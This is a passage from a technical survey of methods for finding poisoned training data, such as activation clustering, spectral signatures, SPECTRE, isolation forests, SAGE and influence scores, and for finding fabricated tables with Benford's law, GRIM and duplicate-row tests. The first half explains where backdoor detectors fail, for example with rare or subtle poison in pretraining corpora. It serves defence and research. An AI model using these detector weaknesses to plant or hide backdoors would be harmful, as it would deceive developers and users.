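Two records with equal perplexity can have very different embeddings, because perplexity is a single number and an embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A model that has learned a backdoor responds differently to records with the trigger, and this difference may be visible in their embeddings. If so, poisoned records might form a separate cluster or lie well away from the clean ones.

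Researchers first tested this idea on classifiers, which give each record one of a fixed set of labels. In a typical experiment, they add a small mark to some pictures of planes and label those pictures "bird". The trained model still recognises ordinary planes but labels marked planes as birds. The training pictures labelled "bird" include both real birds and marked planes, and the model uses different features to assign that label to each group.

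### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for these two groups. They trained a network on the suspect data and saved each record's vector of activations in the last hidden layer, from which the network calculates the label. For each label, they reduced the vectors to ten dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means. K-means starts with two centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

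K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data are poisoned, so Chen and colleagues needed a second step to interpret the split. One clue is size. Poisoned records nearly always ended up in a small cluster of their own, while clean classes tended to split more evenly, although some split 70/30. Another is the silhouette score. If a record's average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the other, its score is

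(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the average over all records is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean classes 0.07 to 0.11, so the ranges overlapped slightly.

The most reliable check was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to label the records in that cluster. The new model mostly gave clean records their original label, but it would classify the marked planes as planes.

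Chen and colleagues originally reported almost perfect F1 scores. F1 is 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R, and is 1 only if both are perfect. With 10% poison in a set of handwritten digits, F1 was 0.9996, compared with 0.158 when they clustered the raw pixels. For traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison in the affected class, F1 was 1.

They also tried one text dataset, film reviews. They added a made-up signature to positive reviews, labelled them negative and made them 10% of the negative class. The method perfectly separated the genuine negative reviews from the poisoned ones, in clusters of 4,798 and 479. The main topics of the smaller cluster included the signature and the words "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

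Later work on images was less encouraging. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean vectors do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets had silhouette scores at least as high as those of sets with backdoors.

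### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, scored records along one direction instead of dividing them into clusters. For all records with a given label, their method averages the vectors and subtracts the average μ from each. It then finds the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the centred vectors as its rows. The score of record i, with vector xᵢ, is its squared projection onto v:

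τᵢ = ((xᵢ − μ) · v)².

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), and two records have the centred vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3). Both are five units from the average, but the first scores 25 and the second scores 0. Direction matters because distance alone could not reliably separate clean from poisoned records in Tran and colleagues' data, where the lengths of the two groups' vectors overlapped substantially.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 marked images to one class, removed the images with the highest scores and retrained. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, no marked images remained after the removal. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the backdoor succeeded at most about one percentage point more often than in a model trained on clean data.

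The method also removes many clean images. It removes 1.5 times the largest expected number of poisoned records from every label, because the analyst doesn't know which label is affected. With an expected maximum of 250, that is 375 images from each of ten labels, or 3,750 in total, so precision can't exceed 6.7%.

### Rare groups and the top direction

The spectral score depends on the poisoned group being large enough to affect the direction of greatest variation. Suppose a share π of the vectors is poisoned, and the mean of the poisoned group is a distance δ from the clean mean. Let σ² be the largest ordinary variance within either group in any direction. The overall mean is πδ from the clean mean and (1 − π)δ from the poisoned mean. Along the line between the groups, their separation therefore adds

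(1 − π)(πδ)² + π((1 − π)δ)² = π(1 − π)δ²

to the variance. For small π, this is about πδ². If πδ² is large compared with σ², the top direction points towards the poisoned group. If it is small, the top direction may instead reflect an ordinary difference, such as the one between birds in flight and birds on the ground.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method reliably separates the groups if δ² ≥ 6σ²/π. They didn't try to minimize the constant 6, so the table also shows the distance at which πδ² equals σ².

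| Poisoned share | Distance at which πδ² = σ² | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5σ | 11σ |
| One in a million | 1,000σ | 2,450σ |

A group 11σ from the clean mean in some direction adds about 5.7σ² to the variance along that direction if it makes up 5% of the records, but only 0.00012σ² if it makes up one in a million. The second increase is too small to identify the direction. An analyst who already knew the direction could probably still find the rare group, because a distance of 11σ would be extreme even among a billion roughly normal records.

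### Whitening the vectors first

Even a large poisoned group can be hard to find if clean records vary more in another direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, dealt with this by whitening the vectors, which means rescaling them so that the clean records have a variance of 1 in every direction. The method first estimates the clean mean μ and the clean covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variances and the relationships between coordinates. It then replaces each vector x with

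z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

Suppose clean records have a variance of 100 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and 5% of records are poisoned and lie 10 units away along B. The poison raises the variance along B from 1 to 5.75, so the ordinary spectral method would still choose A. After whitening, the variance is 1 along A and 5.75 along B, so the method would choose B, the direction that separates the poisoned records from the clean ones.

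The analyst doesn't know which records are clean, so the method needs a robust covariance estimate, one that a small group of outliers barely affects. An ordinary estimate would include the extra variance from the poison, and whitening would then rescale the variance in the poison's direction to 1, as it does in every other direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows formally that all directions look equivalent after non-robust whitening, so the method can do no better than chance at choosing the right one.

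Hayase and colleagues reported that SPECTRE completely removed backdoors whenever the benchmark attacks had worked, including in cases that earlier methods could not handle. But whitening can still miss poisoned records when they are extremely rare. If one record in a million were poisoned in the example, the variance along B would be 1.0001, and sampling error could easily hide the difference from 1.

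### Isolation forests

An isolation forest looks for individual outliers without estimating a covariance or dividing the data by label. To build each tree, it draws a small random sample of records, chooses a coordinate at random and splits the sample at a random value. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every record is alone. A record far from the others usually needs fewer splits. The method builds many trees and sends every record through them, including those not sampled.

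If h is a record's average number of splits and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, its score is

s = 2^(−h/c).

For a sample of 256 records, c is about 10.2. A record that takes an average of 10.2 splits to isolate scores 0.5, which is unremarkable, while one that takes only four splits scores 0.76. The method is fast and works on the numerical columns of a table, where a few splits would isolate a temperature of 60 °C in a weather log.

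Building each tree from a small sample makes planted groups easier to isolate. In a tree built from the whole corpus, 250 similar records would surround one another and need many splits to separate, but a sample of 256 will rarely contain more than one of them.

Embeddings are harder because each split uses only one coordinate. If poisoned records are unusual in 10 of 1,000 coordinates, a path of ten splits has only about a 10% chance of using any of those ten. Pages in rare languages, damaged files and lists of chemical names may be unusual in far more coordinates, so they would probably get higher scores than the poison.

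### From labelled data to a pretraining corpus

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both examine data one label at a time, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still does so for models of computer code. A pretraining corpus has no such labels, so these methods lose both a convenient way to divide the data and the false label that made the poison conspicuous in the classic experiments. In Chen and colleagues' digit data, poisoned vectors were close to clean ones from their original class. Similarly, a marked image of a plane is an outlier among images labeled as birds, but without labels it would not stand out from other planes.

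An analyst could group web pages by topic or website instead, but this would split up planted pages on unrelated subjects, as deduplication by meaning does. The original experiments had hundreds of poisoned records in a class of a few thousand, whereas a corpus might have 250 among a billion documents.

Natural clusters also make poisoned records hard to identify. In image classifiers, activation clustering still worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and Tran and colleagues removed all the poison from a merged class of cats and dogs. Chen and colleagues suspect that their network had not learned to distinguish the three digits because they all had the same label. A language model, however, has to learn the differences between recipes, court decisions and football reports to predict their words. These groups form because they help the model predict text,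 and a trigger helps it in the same way. Without further assumptions, the geometry of the groups therefore can't show which one is a backdoor.

Detection also depends on which model produces the vectors. Tran and colleagues could not detect the poison in raw pixels and needed a network that had learned the backdoor. A general embedding model that never trained on the poisoned records may give no special weight to their trigger. A model trained on the corpus would be more likely to give it that weight, but developers would then have to train on the poison before they could look for it.

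### Anomaly detectors on fine-tuning text

A more recent test used text without class labels. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a collection of mathematics questions and answers. The poisoned examples read like ordinary mathematics exercises but were meant to make a model fine-tuned on the data reveal other people's questions. About 2% of the examples were poisoned, a far higher share than one would expect in a pretraining corpus.

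They tried three anomaly detectors. CVDD learns vectors that describe normal text, DATE learns from artificial tasks on tokens and whole sequences, and SIK converts text embeddings into sparse features. After removing duplicates, they used each detector to flag the most unusual 2% of examples. A language model also judged each question-answer pair for quality and safety. The table gives the F1 scores.

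| Method | Instructions | Responses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 0.024 |

Five of the ten settings caught no poison. The best, CVDD on responses, had 38.8% recall and 36.9% precision, meaning it flagged about 38 poisoned responses and 65 benign ones. If the same error rates held in a billion-document corpus with 250 poisoned documents, about one flagged document in 130,000 would be poisoned.

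DATE had 40% recall on instructions but only 2% precision. It flagged about 100 instructions, so it appears to have caught two of only five distinct poisoned instructions left after deduplication. If so, the 100 poisoned examples shared a handful of instructions, and counting repeats might have been more useful than any of the detectors.

### Comparison with verified examples

Searching is easier if somebody has already found a few poisoned records. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare each record with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. The estimated probability that record x is poisoned is

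p(x) = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ cos(x, xⱼ)).

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified record j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much more the closest records count. The method removes x if p(x) is at least 0.5.

Suppose there are 2 verified poisoned records and 20 clean ones, τ is 13, and x has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to every clean record. If x has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned records, each poisoned record has 49 times the weight of a clean one, and p(x) is 0.83. If its similarity to them is 0.6, p(x) falls to 0.27.

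Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on images. Given 2 poisoned and 20 clean verified images from CIFAR-10, it found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every setting without a trigger. It also removed about 270 to 505 clean images, a false positive rate of 0.6% to 1%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

They also compared it with older methods on four backdoors that left all labels correct. The poisoned images made up 10% of one class. The table shows how often each backdoor still worked after the developers cleaned the data and retrained the model.

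| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering had almost no effect on three of the four, even with a poisoned share that would be very large for a web corpus. So the near-perfect results from 2018 don't hold for every backdoor, even in images.

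Using SAGE on a pretraining corpus would first require verified poisoned records. If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, a person reading at random would have to read about 8 million to find two, assuming they recognised both. The verified clean records also have to cover the data's variety. When Han and colleagues chose the verified clean images at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, SAGE wrongly removed roughly ten times as many clean images. A web corpus has far more topics than CIFAR-10 has classes. The method also assumes that the remaining poison resembles the verified examples, so it is better suited to finding more records from a known campaign than to discovering a new one.

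### Tracing behaviour back to records

Sometimes the first evidence is something the finished model does. If a model keeps recommending the same seed merchant, an analyst can try to find the training records responsible by calculating influence scores. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss on the recommendation, which shows how that loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and let gₓ be the same for training record x. A training step on x with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηgₓ, and so changes the loss on the recommendation by about

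−η (g · gₓ).

If g · gₓ is large and positive, training on x makes the recommendation more likely. Influence functions refine this score to g · H⁻¹gₓ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This estimates how the fully trained model would change if x had slightly more weight in training.

Calculating a gradient for every record takes roughly as much compute as a training pass over the whole corpus. Storage can be a bigger obstacle. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing one for each of C4's 365 million documents would take 730 petabytes, and H would have 10¹⁸ entries. A practical system therefore has to approximate H and either compress the gradients or score only a shortlist of records.

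The method also needs an example of the bad behaviour, because without one there is no g to compare with the training records. Tran and colleagues noted that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors, because the model behaves normally on typical test examples. Chen and colleagues raised a similar objection to defences that measure each record's effect on performance, because the defender has no data with the trigger. If the bad behaviour includes a distinctive name, such as that of the merchant's shop, a text search is a better first step because it takes much less computation. Influence scores are more useful when the responsible records never mention the name.

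*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that needs no known symptom but addresses a much smaller problem. It examines the five documents that a question-answering system retrieves for a question, rather than training data. TRACE measures how strongly each word affects the probability of a stock opening such as "Yes, the answer is:", and selects influential words that recur in several documents. It then repeats the measurement with each selected word as the target, and raises an alarm if influential words recur again.

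With balanced settings, TRACE had an average recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 13% across three models. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with about 9 seconds for a rival method that starts from a known wrong answer. But TRACE needs a specific question and a handful of documents about it, which a pretraining corpus doesn't provide. Its false positive rate also rose to 39% when at least three clean documents supported the correct answer, because it treats their agreement as a sign of poisoning.

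## Digits and diversity of values in a table column

An analyst can test a single table column without a model by counting its values and their digits. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from investigations of fraud and research misconduct, not from training corpora.

### Distinct values and matching pairs

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of distinct values, but it ignores how often each one occurs. Entropy takes this into account. The formula is the same as for the words of a document, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, but pᵢ is now the share of records with value i. The effective number of values, 2^H, is the number of equally common values that would give the same entropy.

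Another measure counts pairs of records with the same value. A column of n records has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and two independent records both have value i with probability pᵢ². The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

M = n(n−1)/2 × Σ pᵢ².

Suppose a program invents 10,000 customers and picks each surname at random from a list of 50. The entropy is about log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, the effective number of surnames is about 50, and the expected number of matching pairs is 49,995,000 × 0.02, or 999,900. In a genuine customer list, Σ pᵢ² might be 0.0005, which gives about 25,000 matching pairs, one-fortieth as many as in the invented list.

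If half the customers were called Smith and the other 49 surnames shared the rest equally, the column would still have 50 distinct values, but its entropy would be 3.81 bits and its effective number of surnames only 14.

Counting matching pairs is especially useful in short columns. In 100 rows, the genuine list would average about 2.5 matching pairs and the invented one 99, so the ratio is still 40. The effective number of values can't exceed 100 in either column, even if the population has many more surnames, so the two columns look more alike on that measure.

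The counts of individual names are another clue, because most names in the invented column occur between 170 and 230 times, whereas real surnames vary much more in frequency. Low diversity alone proves little, because a genuine parish register from a small island may also have only 50 surnames. The analyst therefore needs a reference column from a similar population.

### First digits

Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many natural collections, such as river lengths and populations. The share of numbers that begin with digit d is close to

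P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

*On the authenticity of COVID-19 case figures* explains the pattern through steady growth. A town that grows by 10% a year takes 7.3 years to go from 1,000 to 2,000 people, but only 1.1 years to go from 9,000 to 10,000. Its population begins with 1 for 7.3 of the 24.2 years it takes to grow from 1,000 to 10,000, or 30% of the time.

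The law holds only under certain conditions. Crone and Green (2025) say in *Tools of the data detective* that the values should be quantities with a true zero, ideally range from 1 to 100,000, and not be heavily rounded. Their distribution should not be normal, uniform or exponential. Ages and body temperatures cover too narrow a range. Identification numbers don't follow the law either, as Smith (2013) notes in *Benford-Newcomb Subsequences for Fraud Detection*. Crone and Green also say a test needs at least 250 values, so the average GitTables table, with 142 rows, is too short.

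The usual test is chi-square, which compares the observed count O of each digit with its expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

The χ² test has 8 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the nine possible first digits. If the law holds, χ² exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time.

A trivial departure from Benford's law is enough to make a long column fail the χ² test. Suppose the true share of 1s is one percentage point too high and the share of 9s one point too low. This adds about 2.5 to χ² in a column of 1,000 values, but about 250 in a column of 100,000. *Benford's Law* (2013) found this effect in numbers from textbook answers and test questions. Small sets passed, while larger ones narrowly failed even though they appeared to fit the law at least as well.

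A fabricator who knows Benford's law may choose first digits that follow it. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) proposes tests for this case that use the digits after the first. For example, 4,212 is 4.212 × 10³, so the tests use 0.212, the fractional part of 4.212.

### Last digits and rounding

Digits further to the right are more evenly distributed. Under Benford's law, the second digit is 0 in 12.0% of numbers and 9 in 8.5%, but for the third digit these shares are 10.2% and 9.8%. Last digits can also be roughly even in data that don't follow the law, such as the ages of adults. The last-digit test therefore compares the counts with an even split, in which each digit appears in a tenth of the records. With 9 degrees of freedom, its 5% limit is 16.9.

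Suppose a table contains 200 ages, of which 38 end in 7 and 36 in 8. Two of the other digits occur 15 times each, and six occur 16 times each. The expected count is 20 for every digit, so

χ² = (18² + 16² + 2 × 5² + 6 × 4²) / 20 = 36.3.

A value this high has about a 1 in 29,000 probability of occurring by chance. The ages in a clinical dataset that GPT-4 fabricated also failed a digit test.

A result like this is strong evidence against a table that was already suspect, but not against one found by testing millions of tables. If each of the 4 million tables in T4 had one genuine column of ages, about 140 of those columns would score at least 36.3 by chance.

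People also tend to round numbers, which produces too many values ending in 0 and 5. This is called heaping. If a share h of people round their age to the nearest multiple of 5, and the true last digits are even, the share of ages ending in 0 or 5 is

s = 0.2 + 0.8h.

When h is 30%, s is 44%. In 200 ages, 0 and 5 would each occur 44 times and the other digits 14 times each, which gives a χ² of 72, twice the score of the earlier example. An analyst therefore has to check which digits are too common as well as the score. Where people usually round their ages, a column without heaping may itself be suspicious.

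### Digit tests on known and suspected fabrications

According to Crone and Green, studies in medicine, economics, accounting and biology have used Benford's law to distinguish data in retracted papers from genuine data. They describe an experiment in which the law could detect regression coefficients that people had invented, although it could not detect the numbers without any meaning that people made up in earlier experiments.

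The choice of statistic also affects the results. Eckhartt and Ruxton (2023), in *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, tested data with known problems. A chi-square test with one degree of freedom worked well on first digits, but a Z-test was insensitive. The chi-square test with 8 or 9 degrees of freedom did not work well either, and it produced a possible false positive for an article whose digits caused little concern when plotted.

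*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether statistics could distinguish 28 datasets that researchers had invented for the study from 21 that were presumably genuine. The data were for the Stroop task, a psychology experiment in which people name the ink colour of printed words. Digit tests did no better than chance, while tests of variances, effect sizes and associations between variables ranged from fairly good to excellent. Response times cover a narrow range, which may partly explain why the digit tests failed.

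A larger study, *Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection* (Bosnjak, Dahm and colleagues, 2024), applied both digit tests to the daily numbers of tests billed by 907 COVID-19 test centres in a German city. The health authority already suspected 93 of the centres of fraud because of tip-offs, inspections or unusual figures. Among centres with enough data, the study flagged the 10% with the highest χ². It also flagged centres that billed unusually many tests or reported unusually few positive results. The authority then investigated the flagged centres that it had not previously suspected.

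| Test | Flagged among 93 suspected centres | Flagged among 814 others | Suspicion corroborated among those others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digits | 10 | 57 | 12 |
| Last digits | 8 | 44 | 18 |
| Many tests billed | 23 | 68 | 23 |
| Few positive results | 17 | 71 | 27 |
| At least two of the four | 9 | 52 | 25 |

The first-digit test flagged 11% of the suspected centres and 7% of the others, and the last-digit test flagged 9% and 5%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The last-digit test did better in the follow-up, where the authority corroborated 18 of the 44 new suspicions based on last digits and 12 of the 57 based on first digits.

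These figures don't give the tests' true recall, because the follow-up covered only flagged centres and a corroborated suspicion is not proof of fraud. The digit tests required only 30 days of data, far fewer than the 250 values that Crone and Green recommend. If there isn't time to investigate every flagged centre, Bosnjak and colleagues suggest starting with those flagged by at least two methods.

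### Too little variation

Invented numbers may also vary too little. According to *Can I trust this paper?*, people who alter data to fit a hypothesis tend to remove outliers, which reduces the variation. An analyst can compare a column's standard deviation with that of similar genuine data, or split the column by hospital or month and compare the groups.

The groups' standard deviations can also be too similar. For roughly normal data, a standard deviation calculated from n values has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)). With 15 values per group, that is 19%, so several groups with almost identical standard deviations would be surprising.

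Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, found this pattern in papers by two psychologists, Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters. Crone and Green report that he ran 100,000 simulations for each case. Standard deviations as similar as the published ones occurred in 0.015% of the simulations for Sanna and 0.021% for Smeesters. But Simonsohn already suspected both for other reasons, so these cases don't show how often the test would wrongly flag papers chosen at random.

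Hujoel and Hujoel (2026), in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials*, looked for the opposite irregularity, a large difference in variation between the two arms of a trial. They divided each arm's standard deviation by its mean to get a coefficient of variation, CV. Apart from small corrections, their statistic is

ln(CV of treatment arm / CV of control arm).

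Hujoel and Hujoel's method flags a trial if the statistic is significant at the 5% level and falls outside limits calculated from 175 diabetes trials. In simulations, it rarely flagged legitimate trials. It had adequate recall for one severe form of fabrication, in which copies of the best result replaced at least half of the treatment arm's results. They acknowledge that real fabrication may look different.

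The method flagged 19 of 226 published diabetes trials, and a closer look raised further concerns about 18 of them. That result may overstate how well the method separates problem trials from others, because problems may also be common in trials it doesn't flag. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an audit of 153 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, which found false data in 44%.

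Comparing sites within one trial can also work. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, a review, describes a method tested on a real trial with a centre known to have fabricated data. With some settings, the method always flagged that centre and had a false positive rate of 2%. Other settings did less well, and the trial had only one centre known to be fraudulent.

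### Impossible means

Some tables contain only averages, but these can still be impossible. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), introduced by Nick Brown and James Heathers, applies to averages of whole numbers. The total of N whole numbers is a whole number S, so the mean must equal S/N. If a table reports the mean as M, rounded to D decimal places, then S must satisfy

(M − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) N ≤ S < (M + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) N.

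The mean fails the test if this range contains no whole number. Suppose a table gives the average size of 28 households as 3.48 people. The total number of people would have to be at least 97.30 and less than 97.58, and no whole number falls in that range. A total of 97 gives a mean of 3.46, and 98 gives 3.50.

If a mean is reported to two decimal places and N is below 100, a random value passes with probability N/100. The test would catch about 72% of random means for 28 households, but only 10% for 90 households. At N = 100 or more, practically every mean passes.

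In *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, Crone (2025) ran GRIM on psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data and on similar control papers. The test flagged 2.0% of 831 means from the retracted papers (its recall) and 1.5% of 596 means from the controls (its false positive rate). These rates are uncertain because Crone had to estimate group sizes, which the papers seldom reported.

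Fabricated papers might also pass because a mean correctly calculated from invented whole numbers is always possible. Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist with many retracted papers, invented entire datasets.

GRIM failures often come from honest mistakes or from using the test on unsuitable data. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible mean in around half of the 71 papers they tested. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute in which a critic treated each score as a single rating. Each score was actually the average of two or three ratings, so the correct divisor was 2N or 3N, and some of the "impossible" means were possible.

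Missing final zeros can cause the same problem. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 passes if the writer rounded to one decimal place but fails if it stands for 3.40. Spreadsheets often drop final zeros, so this matters for tables collected from the web.

### Innocent reasons for failing

Many genuine columns fail digit tests by a wide margin. If a shop ends every price in 9, a column of 200 prices scores a χ² of 1,800 on the last-digit test, about 50 times the score of the 200 ages. The test would work on such prices only if the analyst compared them with other shops' prices instead of assuming that all last digits are equally common.

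Measuring instruments and conversions also leave patterns in last digits. A scale that displays weights in steps of 0.2 kilograms produces only even last digits. If a weather station records whole degrees Fahrenheit and a program converts them to Celsius with one decimal place, the last digit is never 5. If the other nine digits are equally common, 200 such temperatures would have a χ² of about 22 and fail the test.

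A capped range affects both digits and variance. If an insurer pays at most 500 euros per claim, many claims may be for exactly 500. Some databases enter 999 for a missing value, and some forms fill in 1 January when the user leaves the date blank. Such codes and defaults lower the entropy and add matching pairs, even though nobody has invented an observation. Bosnjak and colleagues considered a fixed number of daily appointments as a possible innocent cause of unusual digits among the test centres.

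A failed test can reveal a problem worth fixing even when nobody has committed fraud. *Order Statistics and Benford's Law* reports that tests based on the law found download errors, rounded values and wrongly ordered records in financial data.

### Why passing proves little

Shuffling a genuine column of ages gives most people someone else's age but leaves the number of distinct values, the entropy, the matching pairs, the digits and the variance unchanged. No test that uses only this column can detect the shuffle. Values drawn at random from the genuine column, or from a distribution that fits it well, differ from it only by sampling error, so they will usually pass too.

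Language models can produce plausible columns too. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o generated tables of surgical patients. When the researchers gave it descriptive statistics from a real database, its tables closely matched the real data.

*Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* seems to contradict this. The study added 50 fake samples to gene copy number measurements from 100 tumour samples. The researchers made the fakes with random numbers, by resampling real values, or with methods normally used to fill in missing data. Classifiers trained on digit frequencies distinguished real from fake samples with near-perfect accuracy.

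However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples of the fakes, and each sample contained many measurements. If a fake sample combines values from different patients, its overall mix of digits may be unusual even when every column looks normal on its own.

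## Duplicate rows and relations between columns

Shuffling a column of real ages doesn't affect any single-column test, but it may record a ten-year-old as having a mortgage and three children. An analyst can catch such errors by comparing columns. Comparing whole rows can also reveal that somebody copied records instead of collecting them.

### Exact duplicates and repeated blocks

A program can find identical rows by hashing each one, as it does with documents. Identical rows are more suspicious when more different rows are possible. Suppose a table describes 1,000 people in five yes/no columns, each evenly split and independent of the others. Two people agree in all five with probability 1/32, so about 15,600 of the 499,500 pairs of rows will be identical. With 40 such columns, only about one table in two million would contain an identical pair.

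Real tables can contain many duplicates even when they are wide. N-BaIoT, a public dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices, has 115 columns of measurements. Yet Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) found in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* that about 41% of its 1.77 million rows were exact copies. This is probably because devices keep sending the same kind of message.

A repeated block of consecutive rows is much stronger evidence of copying than a single repeated row. If any two days in a 10,000-day weather log have a 1/500 chance of sharing the same temperature and rainfall, about 100,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs of days should match. If the days were independent, two five-day runs would match with probability (1/500)⁵, and the expected number of repeated five-day runs in the whole log would be 0.0000016.

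In real data, days are not independent, and a broken sensor can record the same values for weeks, so an analyst should ignore runs in which nothing changes. Merging two files that overlap by a week also creates a repeated block. The test needs the original order of the rows, which anyone can destroy by sorting the table.

### Each row's closest match

An interviewer who has to fill a quota can copy a real interview and change a few answers. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, point out that such copies preserve the expected relations between variables and can pass tests based on Benford's law. Their own test gives each respondent i the score

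mᵢ = the largest share of questions on which i and any other respondent gave the same answer.

If Anna agrees with Ben on 75% of the questions and with Carla on 25%, and there are no other respondents, Anna's score is 75%. Kuriakose and Robbins concluded that a survey probably contains falsified data if more than 5% of respondents score above 85%. Nearly one in five of the widely used international surveys they examined exceeded that limit.

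The limit is based partly on 100,000 simulated surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes/no questions. No simulated respondent scored above 85%. In two long-running American surveys, fewer than 0.05% of respondents did.

Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) objected in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* that honest surveys can also exceed the limit. They had an interest in the outcome because they worked for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation whose international surveys were among those tested. But anyone can check their main argument with a short calculation.

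The simulated respondents appear to have answered yes or no with equal probability, so any two of them agreed on a question half the time. Real questions often have a majority answer. If a share q of people answer yes, two people agree with probability

p = q² + (1 − q)².

If questions are independent and all have the same p, the probability that two people agree on more than 85 of 100 questions is

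P = Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 86 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 100. Multiplying P by the 499,500 pairs gives the expected number of pairs above the limit.

| Agreement rate p | Split of answers | Expected pairs above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 to 50 | 0.00000002 |
| 0.6 | 72 to 28 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 82 to 18 | 79 |

At an agreement rate of 0.6, only about one in 150 surveys without fraud would contain such a pair, so even a few pairs would be suspicious. At 0.7, a survey without fraud should contain about 79 such pairs. If every question splits 82 to 18, about 8% of respondents would belong to at least one of these pairs, and the survey would fail the 5% rule even without fraud.

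The number of questions matters as much as the agreement rate. With p at 0.6 and 40 questions instead of 100, the expected number of pairs is 72. Honest respondents therefore produce more matches on short questionnaires than on long ones. Questions with few answer options also produce more matches, and so do larger samples, because each respondent has more possible partners.

Simmons and colleagues repeated the simulations with a different share of yes answers for each question, chosen at random between 0 and 1. This gives an average agreement rate of two thirds. With 1,000 respondents, the median share of respondents scoring above 85% was 91% for 20 questions and 15% for 60.

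They also applied the test to four American telephone surveys with monitored interviews, where they had little reason to suspect fraud. Between 12% and 39% of respondents scored above 85%. In a large survey on religion, the share was at most 6% in random samples of about 1,000 people. It was 39% among Mormons and 33% among atheists, whose answers were more alike, and 1% among Jews.

These results rule out a single limit for all surveys, but they don't show that the surveys Kuriakose and Robbins flagged are sound. Robbins continued to defend the test in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016). A fairer version of the test would compare groups that answered the same questionnaire. In the religion survey, for example, three firms conducted the interviews, and the share of high scores was between 4% and 7% for each. If one firm had reached 30% with similar respondents,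 its interviews would have deserved a closer look.

### Correlations that are too weak or too strong

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two numerical columns follow a straight line. It is 0 if they have no linear relation, and 1 or −1 if they lie exactly on a line. To compare r with a reference value, an analyst can convert both with

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

For roughly normal data in a table of n rows, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.5 in a trusted table but only 0.05 in a suspect table of 103 rows. The z values are 0.55 and 0.05, and the standard error is 0.1, so they differ by five standard errors. Somebody may have filled in the two columns separately.

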